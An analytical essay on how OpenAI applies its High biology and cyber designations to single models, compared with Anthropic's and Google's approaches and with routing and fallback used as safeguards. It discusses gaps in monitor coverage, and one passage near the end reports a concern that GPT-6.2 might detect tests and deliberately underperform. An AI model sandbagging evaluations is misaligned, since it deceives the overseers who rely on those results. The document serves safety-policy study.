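The missing biology results for gpt-5-main are a more serious problem for per-model designation, because only OpenAI could supply them. The argument that any model weaker than gpt-5-thinking must be below High holds only if OpenAI measured gpt-5-thinking correctly.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that OpenAI did not train a version of GPT-5 for maximum biology capability, although it had the necessary data and had done so for the weaker open model gpt-oss. He thought this might be one reason OpenAI lacked definitive evidence about GPT-5. If he is right, gpt-5-thinking may have been more capable in biology than OpenAI believed, and a somewhat weaker model could also have been close to the High threshold.

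OpenAI had a reason to treat the two releases differently. Anyone can download and retrain an open model, but an attacker can't retrain gpt-5-thinking because its weights stay on OpenAI's servers. Mowshowitz said he understood why OpenAI made this distinction, but he would still have liked to see the test. At a minimum, he wanted OpenAI to run it before letting customers fine-tune GPT-5.

Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI should run its preparedness tests only on the pro version, except where time is limited, because pro is the strongest. OpenAI did test pro in biology. Testing only the strongest version makes sense if the result applies to the whole family, because the weaker models then don't need testing. It makes less sense if OpenAI designates one model and leaves others out, because a high score for the strongest version doesn't show how far behind the others are.

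OpenAI could have avoided the problem by publishing a finding that gpt-5-main, the fast model, was below High, or by applying the reasoning models' safeguards to it as a precaution. By August 2026 OpenAI had gone further and was treating both of ChatGPT's new default models as High, according to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

### Five cases

The table applies per-model designation to five situations a ChatGPT user could face after the GPT-5 launch. The "full set" means the biology training, automated checks and account enforcement that OpenAI described for its larger reasoning models.

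| What happens | Model that answers | Safeguards OpenAI described | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request stays on the fast model | gpt-5-main | Safe-completions and general usage policies | The model's biology results, and whether the biology monitors cover it |
| The router sends the request to the reasoning model | gpt-5-thinking | Full set | The share of biology requests that take this path |
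| The conversation switches midway | Both, in turn | Full set for gpt-5-thinking's turns | Whether the checks also cover the fast model's turns |
| A usage limit moves the user to a mini model | gpt-5-main-mini or gpt-5-thinking-mini | Full set for gpt-5-thinking-mini only | How the system chooses between the two |
| The user picks the model | The chosen model | Depends on the choice | Whether biology requests get extra checks when a user picks the fast model |

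A short question about a pathogen may stay on gpt-5-main because it looks easy. gpt-5-main also comes closest to the reasoning model on brief factual questions. Questions about a failed experiment are more complex and more likely to go to gpt-5-thinking. The router may therefore send many of the most worrying questions to the monitored model, although OpenAI did not say it designed the router to do this. How often that happens is unknown.

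When the router sends a request to the reasoning model, per-model designation works as intended. A free user who has never heard of gpt-5-thinking gets the same monitoring as a subscriber who selected it by name. The remaining risk comes from jailbreaks and from dangerous answers that the monitor misses, and neither depends on whether the user or the router chose the model.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that routing happens "on a per-message basis" and that a switch away from the default model is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). A single conversation can therefore go from the fast model to the reasoning model and back.

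Suppose gpt-5-main answers a general question about how laboratories grow cells. The user then asks why an experiment failed, and the router sends that message to gpt-5-thinking, whose answer the monitor checks. Finally, the user asks for a summary with more detail, which looks easy, so the router sends it back to gpt-5-main. The fast model now has the reasoning model's analysis in its context, and the monitor may not check what gpt-5-main adds.

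OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether its automated checks continue when a conversation returns to gpt-5-main. It wrote that the checks run for all gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini "traffic", which suggests that they stop. But it also wrote that it scans "conversations" with those two models to find accounts to ban, which could include every turn. Keeping the checks on for the rest of a conversation once a High model has been used would remove most of the difficulty without changing the designation, though users could still carry information from one conversation to another.

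Subscribers who use up their weekly Thinking messages move to gpt-5-thinking-mini, which has the full set of safeguards, so the change does little to weaken protection.

The fallback for ordinary messages is less clear. Press reports called it "GPT-5 mini", which in the API was the name of the reasoning version. OpenAI's system card described a mini version of "each model", which suggests that the router still chose between a fast mini model and a reasoning one. If gpt-5-main-mini answers, the user has moved from one model without the High designation to another. The mini model is probably less capable than gpt-5-main, but OpenAI published no biology results for either model.

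When a subscriber selects Fast or Thinking, the router no longer decides between the two, so the average risk becomes the selected model's own risk. Thinking comes with the full set of safeguards, but Fast keeps the conversation on gpt-5-main, where any weakness in that model's protection applies to every message.

Designating "ChatGPT with its router" would also not have covered developers who requested gpt-5-chat-latest through the API, because their requests never passed through the router. To cover those requests, OpenAI would have had to designate gpt-5-main itself or extend the biology safeguards to it without a designation, as it did for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

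## How OpenAI's fast models came to be treated as High

For about nine months after the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI appears to have reserved the High designation in biology for reasoning models. In May 2026 it first treated a fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as High, and in July it designated all three models of a new family at once. Unlike gpt-5-main, which answered without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 Instant had a reasoning setting, which OpenAI kept low.

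The table gives OpenAI's wording for each release. In the later rows, Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and Sol is a larger one.

| Date | Release | OpenAI's position on biology and chemistry | Fast model treated as High? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" | Unclear at the time; later wording implies not |
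| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant and Thinking | "continuing to treat gpt-5.2-thinking as High capability", but also "this launch" | Probably not |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, like "other recent models" | No fast model in the release |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Safety approach "largely the same" as for GPT-5.2 Instant | No, as later wording implies |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | "continuing to treat gpt-5.4-thinking as High capability" | No fast model in the release |
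| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | "the first Instant model that we are treating as High capability" | Yes |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | "treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" | Yes |
| 6 August 2026 | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT | High for both | Yes |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | "treating GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High capability" | Yes |
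| 30 October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights as GPT-6 Astra | High | No fast model in the release |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Both meet "the High threshold" | No Luna model in the release |

### GPT-5.1 and the blurred line between fast and reasoning models

In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to treat "GPT-5.1" as High, as it had "GPT-5 at launch". The release contained two models, and OpenAI did not say which it meant. Read literally, the sentence covers GPT-5.1 Instant and implies that gpt-5-main had been High since August. The addendum contains no biology scores that might have settled the question.

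A month later, OpenAI described its earlier decisions more narrowly. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, lists only gpt-5.1-thinking and gpt-5-thinking as models OpenAI had treated as High so far. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls GPT-5.5 Instant the first Instant model to get the designation. If that is right, neither GPT-5.1 Instant nor gpt-5-main, which OpenAI had renamed GPT-5 Instant, had it. Most likely, OpenAI wrote "GPT-5.1" in November when it meant the reasoning model, much as it had written "this launch" in August.

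The May 2026 statement is the clearest evidence that OpenAI never treated gpt-5-main as High, but it is not a finding that the model was below the threshold.

GPT-5.1 Instant also had what OpenAI called adaptive reasoning, which let the model decide when to think before responding. This blurred the original GPT-5 family's division between fast and reasoning models. The router, now called GPT-5.1 Auto, still chose between Instant and Thinking, but if it chose Instant, that model then decided whether to reason.

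Adaptive reasoning weakened the case for not treating the fast model as High, because GPT-5.1 Instant would presumably reason before answering the questions a fast model was most likely to get wrong, such as why an experiment failed. OpenAI did not say how long Instant could reason or how much this improved its answers, so the model may still have been far behind GPT-5.1 Thinking. But a user who manually selected Instant could now get some reasoning from a model without the High designation.

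### Separate releases in early 2026

OpenAI's wording for GPT-5.2 was as inconsistent as it was for GPT-5. When OpenAI announced the designation, it named only gpt-5.2-thinking and wrote that it had applied the safeguards "for this model". The biology section instead referred to "this launch" and added that "these models remain on the cusp" of being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm. The equivalent sentence in the GPT-5 card referred to only one model.

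The plural could mean that OpenAI now thought GPT-5.2 Instant was close to the threshold too. It could also be a slip, since OpenAI discussed biology results for only one GPT-5.2 model, gpt-5.2-thinking. The difference mattered because GPT-5.2 Instant became the default for free users that month. GPT-5.2 Instant was also somewhat easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.1 Instant in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI attributed some of the change to grading errors and the rest to what looked like a real regression on requests about illicit activity.

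In March 2026 OpenAI released its fast and reasoning models separately. GPT-5.3 Instant came out on 3 March and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Instant. Each model had its own system card, so a phrase such as "this launch" could refer to only one model.

The introduction to the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) does not mention a High designation and describes the safety approach as largely the same as for GPT-5.2 Instant. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) continues the High designation in biology and adds one in cybersecurity. OpenAI had first used the High label for cybersecurity in February, for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It wrote in that model's card that it was treating the model as High in biology "like other recent models", a phrase that fits the reasoning models but not the Instant ones.

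### GPT-5.5 Instant in cybersecurity

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, it treated the model as High in both cybersecurity and biology. It gave much clearer reasons for cybersecurity than for biology.

OpenAI based the cyber designation on tests at "xhigh" reasoning effort, although it deploys the model at low effort. The tests were of three kinds:

- **Capture the flag:** the model attacks deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
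- **CVE-Bench:** the model looks for and exploits real flaws in web applications, with only a general description of the task.
- **Cyber range:** the model carries out a complete attack on a simulated network.

On capture the flag and CVE-Bench, GPT-5.5 Instant scored above GPT-5.4 Thinking and below GPT-5.5 Thinking. On the cyber range, it solved 10 of 13 scenarios, compared with nine for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 12 for GPT-5.5 Thinking. So at its highest effort, the fast model was about as capable at hacking as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

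OpenAI relied on precedent to treat GPT-5.5 Instant as High, because the model closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking. It had treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High because that model closely matched GPT-5.3-Codex and reached all of OpenAI's "canary" thresholds, test scores that serve as early warnings. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain GPT-5.4 Thinking had High cyber capability but could not rule it out. It also had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that capability. Each step is reasonable, but the fast model's designation goes back to a precaution OpenAI took with an earlier model.

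Because GPT-5.5 Instant was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several general measures, OpenAI considered it below High in AI self-improvement without running the tests for that category. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-5-main in biology, because it had never found gpt-5-thinking to be below High there.

### GPT-5.5 Instant in biology

For biology, OpenAI wrote only that it was treating "this launch" as High. Its results on four tests do not make the reason obvious:

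- On virology troubleshooting, the model beat the median expert score of 22.1%.
- On ProtocolQA, which asks for the error in a published laboratory procedure, it fell short of the expert score of 54%.
- On tacit knowledge, it scored just above the experts' 80% if every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer counts as correct, and below 80% otherwise.
- On TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures, it scored below the models OpenAI compared it with and below the 36.4% expert baseline.

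The tacit knowledge result is weaker than it sounds. The set has only 60 questions, so "just above" could mean a margin of about one question, or 1.7 percentage points. Counting refusals as correct gives the highest score the model could have reached, since it might not have been able to answer some of the questions it refused. The refusals also show that OpenAI tested a version that still declined some requests, and a helpful-only version would have given a more direct measure.

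GPT-5.5 Instant was therefore weakest on the two tests where a model must find a laboratory fault without a list of options. OpenAI had cited the same weakness in August 2025 when it concluded that its open model gpt-oss-120b was below High, but it still gave GPT-5.5 Instant the High designation in May 2026.

There are simpler explanations for treating GPT-5.5 Instant as High than unpublished results, though OpenAI may have had some. The model performed similarly to recent reasoning models on tacit knowledge. Like gpt-5.2-thinking, it passed 80% only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The biology safeguards already existed, and OpenAI had to add monitoring and account enforcement for cybersecurity anyway, so leaving biology out would have saved it little.

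In tests on synthetic biology prompts, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant's own training had become less reliable at preventing unsafe answers. It reported that the model and the new automated monitors together did significantly better. The model was also easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.3 Instant in a general test, although OpenAI was still revising that test and called the result "directional rather than definitive".

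In the same card, OpenAI wrote that it had "activated" the biology safeguards for the first Instant model it treated as High. The wording suggests, but does not prove, that earlier Instant models did not have all of those safeguards.

### Maximum capability, deployed capability and precaution

OpenAI can designate a model by its maximum capability, meaning what the model can do at its strongest setting. It did this for GPT-5.5 Instant in cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework calls for this approach. The designation stays valid if OpenAI later raises the model's reasoning effort, which requires no retraining. It also accounts for theft, because someone who stole the weights could run them at any effort. However, OpenAI may put safeguards on abilities that no ChatGPT user can reach.

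A designation based on deployed capability would depend on what users can get from the model at its low-effort setting. This would match the safeguards more closely to the danger, but any change to the setting could require a new assessment. Users might recover some of the ability lost at low effort by asking the model to write out its working in the answer. OpenAI published no low-effort capability scores for GPT-5.5 Instant, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model would have been designated High on this basis.

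OpenAI can treat a model as High as a precaution if it only thinks the model might be close to the threshold. This best explains why OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in biology, even though the model missed the expert baselines on both open-ended tests.

Testing at maximum effort would have added little for gpt-5-main, which was not a reasoning model and had no reasoning setting to turn up, but a precautionary designation could have covered it. A fast model released nine months later still scored below the experts on TroubleshootingBench, so gpt-5-main probably would have too, although newer models are not always better at everything. Under the standard OpenAI applied in May 2026, however, scoring below the experts would not have been enough to exclude gpt-5-main from the High designation.

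By August 2026 OpenAI was combining the approaches. According to its card for the updated GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI tested capability at maximum effort to get an upper bound. It ran its general safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest effort it offers, because that setting accounts for "the vast majority of usage". A model is probably also easiest to manipulate at low effort.

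Combining a model's greatest ability with its weakest resistance to dangerous requests gives a pessimistic estimate of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's help is worth 0.5 to an attacker at low reasoning effort and 1.0 at maximum, and that it answers 7% of dangerous requests unsafely at low effort and 2% at maximum. The risk is 0.035 at low effort (0.5 × 0.07) and 0.02 at maximum (1.0 × 0.02). The combined estimate is 0.07 (1.0 × 0.07), which is higher than the risk at either setting. This is a sensible way to decide whether a model needs safeguards, but it overstates the danger to the public.

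### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was treating all three models in the family, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Before the general release, it had used the same sentence for a preview that it limited, at the US government's request, to a small group of trusted partners.

Naming each model removed the ambiguity of "this launch", but OpenAI did not give all three the same protection. It gave Sol and Terra activation classifiers, which monitor the model as it generates an answer and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. It did not list these classifiers for Luna. OpenAI says it tailors the safeguards to what each High model can do, but requires every set to sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI can therefore designate a fast model as High without slowing it down with every check it applies to the flagship.

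On 6 August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of Sol and Luna. It kept the July versions in its Codex and ChatGPT Work products, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at the same time. OpenAI distinguished them by month and decided the updated versions' designation separately.

The next table compares the fast models' biology results with the scores OpenAI uses to indicate High capability. In 2026, OpenAI raised the virology threshold from 22.1%, the median expert's score, to 31%, its estimate of the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

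| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-6 Luna (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Above 22.1%; no figure in the text | Above | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | Below | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Just above, counting refusals as correct | 82.97%, counting refusals as correct | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Above | 38.6% |

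OpenAI said it continued to treat GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna as High because each scored above the threshold on three of the four tests. GPT-5.5 Instant had done so on at most two.

GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol also passed only two of the tests, though Sol scored 79.2% on tacit knowledge, less than a point below the threshold. In an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated both as High anyway and noted that it had done the same for their GPT-5.6 predecessors. OpenAI evidently does not require a model to pass most of the tests before treating it as High.

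Refusals may explain some of the lower scores. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations (*GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, 2026). It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on a test of biological risk knowledge and scored 63.3%. Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%, or 85.0% if refusals count as correct.

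The same weights can therefore score well below an 80% threshold or pass it, depending on how often the model refuses. For the same reason, GPT-6 Luna's 69.2% may understate its knowledge. The Rosalind result also indicates that Astra has High capability in biology, because a stricter refusal limit or a narrower customer list doesn't change what the weights can do.

Infobae reports that Rosalind passed three of the four High tests after the adjustment for refusals, and that OpenAI kept the designation on that basis.

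By September 2026 OpenAI was publishing a fast model's biology capability scores and the rate at which its training failed to prevent unsafe answers. It had published neither for gpt-5-main. GPT-6 Luna, the smaller model, scored lower than GPT-6 Sol on all four biology tests, but OpenAI found that it gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of prompts about severe biological misuse, compared with 0.2% for Sol. On dual-use prompts the rates were 3.8% for Luna and 2.0% for Sol. OpenAI measured these rates without the monitors it runs on both models.

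OpenAI also treated GPT-6 Luna as below Critical without testing it separately against that threshold, because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test and Sol was below Critical.

### What became of the plan for a single model

Some users now have the single model for fast and slow answers that OpenAI planned in 2025, but the company still runs several models.

GPT-5.1 brought OpenAI's fast and reasoning models closer together. Instant could reason when needed, and Thinking adjusted its reasoning time to the question, but they were still separate models with a router between them. The bigger change came in August 2026, when Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol with a slider for choosing how much effort ChatGPT uses, so that one model gave them both quick and slow answers. OpenAI described the lowest effort settings as "like in instant", a reference to the former Instant model.

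Free and Go users got a different default model, evidently Luna. OpenAI was still updating the two separately named models in October, as the title of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) indicates. In the August card, OpenAI did not present the slider as completing its 2025 plan.

Since the merger, subscribers who use Sol have a High model at every position of the slider, so asking for a quicker answer no longer moves a conversation to a model without the designation. Free users who stay on Luna also have a High model. The old division may have lasted longer in the API, where developers could still use GPT-5 Instant.

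### The position in December 2026

OpenAI's most recent determination appears to be in its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that both models meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry and the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

That wording is firmer than any OpenAI had used for biology in earlier releases. In December 2025 it still said it had no definitive evidence and that its models were on the cusp. By March 2026 it had dropped both statements from the biology section of its cards, but it still wrote that it was "treating" models as High. In August it cited the number of tests passed, and in November it presented High capability as a finding.

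Better biology scores do not seem to explain the last step. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse on the High-level tests and slightly better on the Critical-level ones. He was concerned that the models might recognise when OpenAI is testing them and deliberately do worse. He thought they probably did not deserve the Critical label in biology, but he was not confident.

The GPT-6.2 card doesn't cover a Luna model, so GPT-6 Luna's High designation from September seems to be the latest for a fast model. OpenAI still assesses each model in a release separately. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

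## Other ways to set the unit, and routing used as a safeguard

OpenAI usually applies the High designation to individual models. A company could instead apply such a label to a model at its strongest setting, to a whole family of models, or to a product such as ChatGPT, including its router. The choice determines what the company has to test and protect.

| Unit | What the company must test | What it must guard | What it can get wrong |
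|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Every model in the release, including the weaker ones | Each model that reaches the threshold, wherever people use it | A weaker model may get no test, and the effects of combining models go unmeasured |
| Model at its strongest setting | The model with the most computation and the best tools | The whole model, or only that setting | Guarding the whole model burdens ordinary use, while guarding one setting assumes that the others are much weaker |
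| Model family | The strongest member | Every member | Weak members carry unnecessary safeguards, and the strongest member may differ by subject |
| Whole product | The system as users meet it, and its parts | Every answer the product gives | It leaves out the API and stolen weights, and a change to the router may require a new assessment |

In practice, companies mix these units, often using one to measure capability and another to decide on safeguards.

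### Anthropic's levels for single models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with its own set of protections. In May 2025 it released two models together, deploying Claude Opus 4, the more capable one, under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defends its weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 requires stronger protection against both misuse and theft, enough to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

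Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes both as "hybrid reasoning" models. Each has a quick default mode and a slower extended thinking mode, as Gradient Flow's *Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4* explains. Anthropic assigned one AI Safety Level (ASL) to each model, covering both modes, so Opus 4 was under ASL-3 even when giving quick answers, and Sonnet 4 was under ASL-2 even when using extended thinking. OpenAI's High biology designation, by contrast, applied to GPT-5's reasoning models but not its fast ones.

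Anthropic was no more certain about Opus 4 than OpenAI was about gpt-5-thinking, writing that it had not yet determined whether the model's capabilities required ASL-3. But its policy applies the higher standard both when a model reaches a threshold and when Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

That default matters most for the weaker model, Sonnet 4, which would have fallen under ASL-3 if Anthropic had reached no conclusion about it. Choosing ASL-2 therefore amounted to a public claim that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent default, so OpenAI could leave its fast model, gpt-5-main, with neither a designation nor a finding.

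By 2026 Anthropic was also selling one underlying model as two products. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the September update kept this arrangement, with Fable 5.1 generally available and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners.

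The two products must have the same capability rating, as must OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, which also share weights, but their safeguards can differ because their customers do. Anthropic also set one rule for a whole class of models, keeping all traffic to "Mythos-class" models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. The rule also applies to future models of similar or greater capability, which would include any fast model that was capable enough.

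### Google's assessment of a stronger setting

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. Google assessed its risks separately six days before OpenAI released GPT-5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that the company ran its full set of evaluations because of "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already assessed.

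Google's equivalent of High is a Critical Capability Level. At the time, a model reached the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk if it could significantly help someone with few resources and so substantially increase their ability to cause a mass casualty event. The baseline was a person without generative AI. Google also sets an "alert threshold" below the level as an early warning.

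Deep Think reached the alert threshold. The main evidence came from eight experts inside Google and seven outside it, who worked through scenarios of an attack by someone with few resources. They estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over searching the web in some parts of the process. Google wrote that it needed more study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the level itself. As a precaution, it released the model with measures to block dangerous answers, limits on use, monitoring and account bans.

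OpenAI faced a similar choice with gpt-5-thinking-pro, which, like Deep Think, uses parallel computation, and gave it the same designation as the ordinary gpt-5-thinking. Google had found Gemini 2.5 Pro below all of its critical levels, so it added the new biological safeguards only to the stronger Deep Think. This spares users of the ordinary model from those safeguards, but it is justified only if that model is clearly weaker. The cases also differ because Google gave Deep Think additional training in multi-step reasoning, so it was more than the same model run at a higher setting.

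A setting is also harder to define than a model. Google tested a preliminary version of Deep Think that used a slightly different thinking prompt from the released version and handled long answers differently. Google did not think these differences affected its assessment, and they sound minor. But a company that designates a setting has to make this judgement every time its engineers change the prompt or the software around the model.

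Google later settled the question that its precautionary designation of Deep Think had left open. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, states that subsequent analysis confirmed that Deep Think did not reach the critical level.

After revising its framework, Google judged that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold in this area, but it kept safeguards in place for that model.

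### Families and later versions

A family is a convenient unit for ruling out a risk, because a finding about its strongest member can save a company from testing each of the others. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it wrote that tests of near-final versions indicated that "GPT-5.1 models" had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

Family treatment is less efficient because, if the strongest member reaches the threshold, the company has to put safeguards on every member, including small models that may be harmless. OpenAI accepted something close to this when it designated all three GPT-5.6 models.

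New versions raise the same problem over time, since a company can't repeat every test after every update. Google DeepMind runs its early-warning tests on a new frontier model before the first external release. It reassesses later versions only if general capability tests show meaningful new abilities or a material rise in performance. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran the full set of weapons-related tests on a similar earlier version, then a limited set on the final one to look for changes. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4.1 as an update to Opus 4 and published an addendum to the Claude 4 card with new biological tests.

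The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, formalizes this kind of comparison. A company may test a model less if it can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known difference that could be expected to increase the risk. The company makes the comparison separately for each kind of risk.

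The European Commission's guidelines on the Act also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its initial large training run and including later development by the same company, so a new name alone doesn't create a new model.

This approach would suit a fast model released beside a stronger one, because the company could rely on the stronger model's assessment if it published a short comparison. For GPT-5, lower biology scores for gpt-5-main would have been a good start but not enough alone. OpenAI judged the risk from gpt-5-thinking acceptable partly because of the monitors around it, so a weaker model without those monitors is not necessarily as safe.

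### Testing the whole product

None of these companies has made a whole product its unit for biological risk. Outsiders would find that unit hard to use, as Fable 5 illustrates. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reported in 2026 that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model, because Anthropic's safeguards refused some of their prompts or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because of the 30-day retention rule.

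A score from such a test describes what a customer gets, which is useful for judging the product. It reveals little about what the strongest model inside can do, which is what matters if someone steals the weights or the company lifts the safeguards for selected customers.

In its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, so that no other model could contribute to the score. Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. The tests measured how the safeguards performed under straightforward use.

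### Routing a flagged request to another model

The ordinary GPT-5 router chooses a model mainly by how hard a question is. A company can also use routing as a safeguard by sending potentially harmful requests to a different model.

OpenAI used routing as a safeguard for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitor with the same two steps as the biology monitor. It looks for harmful content and for high-risk work that has both defensive and offensive uses. OpenAI uses the results to route "some high-risk traffic to less capable models", track risky accounts and pick out possible serious threats for closer study. OpenAI did not name the less capable models.

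In 2025 OpenAI had started routing some sensitive conversations in the opposite direction, such as those in which a user shows signs of acute distress. These go to a reasoning model even if the user had picked a faster one. A weaker model is safer when the danger is that an answer will be too useful, as in a cyberattack or a weapons project. But a careless or encouraging answer could harm someone in distress, so OpenAI wants the model that follows its guidelines most reliably to handle those conversations.

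The safest model for such a conversation can change with each update, so a company that routes for this purpose has to compare its models again each time. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant but slightly worse than the October version. When it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI said it would keep measuring undesired responses after launch and might add measures "such as routing to specific safer models".

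Anthropic has published the most detailed arrangement for sending requests to a weaker model. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check every request, and if one flags it, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback. The table is based on two Anthropic help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, as they stood after the September 2026 releases.

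| Model the user selected | Model that answers a flagged biology request | Model that answers a flagged cybersecurity request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | No fallback for biology | Opus 4.8 |

Users see a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. Anthropic had first planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness on one subject, the development of advanced language models, without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologised and replaced this measure with a visible fallback, as Willison recorded.

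Rerouting's main advantage over refusing is that people with harmless requests still get an answer, though a weaker one. In OpenAI's test of its cybersecurity monitor on difficult examples, only 24.1% of the answers the monitor flagged were harmful or high-risk. If OpenAI blocked everything the monitor flagged, most of the answers it blocked on a set like that would be acceptable.

Fallback also let Anthropic release Fable 5 weeks or months sooner. The company launched it with almost all biology questions going to a weaker model, rather than waiting until it had refined the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a rewritten classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Fable 5 now answers most everyday health questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic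 does not recommend Fable for professional biology research.

### What fallback requires of the weaker model

A company can use a safer model as a fallback for dangerous requests only if it has assessed each model separately, even though users experience one product. If Anthropic had given all of Claude a single rating, it would have had no basis for choosing where to send a flagged request.

A short calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the judgement about the weaker model matters so much. Suppose that the classifier catches a share q of dangerous requests. Let r_s be the risk when the strong model answers such a request and r_w the risk when the weaker one does. The average risk with fallback is:

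R = q × r_w + (1 − q) × r_s

If the company refused flagged requests, only the second term would remain. With r_s = 1, r_w = 0.1 and a classifier that catches 90%, the risk is 0.10 with refusals and 0.19 with fallback. If the classifier catches 99%, the risk with refusals falls to 0.01, but the risk with fallback falls only to about 0.11, nearly all of it from the weaker model. A better classifier can't bring the risk with fallback below r_w, so the weaker model has to be acceptable for the requests the company considers most dangerous.

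Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5 follows this pattern. Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology, and that Opus 5 is less capable in biology and can't help such a person as much. It later found that Opus 5.5 was more capable in biology than Opus 5, so Opus 5.5 wasn't a suitable fallback even though it was less capable than Fable. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 classifiers similar to Fable's and made Opus 5 its fallback.

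Each subject also needs a separate judgement. Opus 5 is weak enough in biology to take over from Fable 5, but Anthropic considers it strong enough in cybersecurity that some of its own requests go to Opus 4.8. The same would apply at OpenAI. GPT-5.2-Codex, which preceded GPT-5.3-Codex, was below High in cybersecurity, so it is a plausible destination for flagged cybersecurity requests. It would be a poor destination for biology requests if OpenAI counted it among the "other recent models" that it treated as High in biology.

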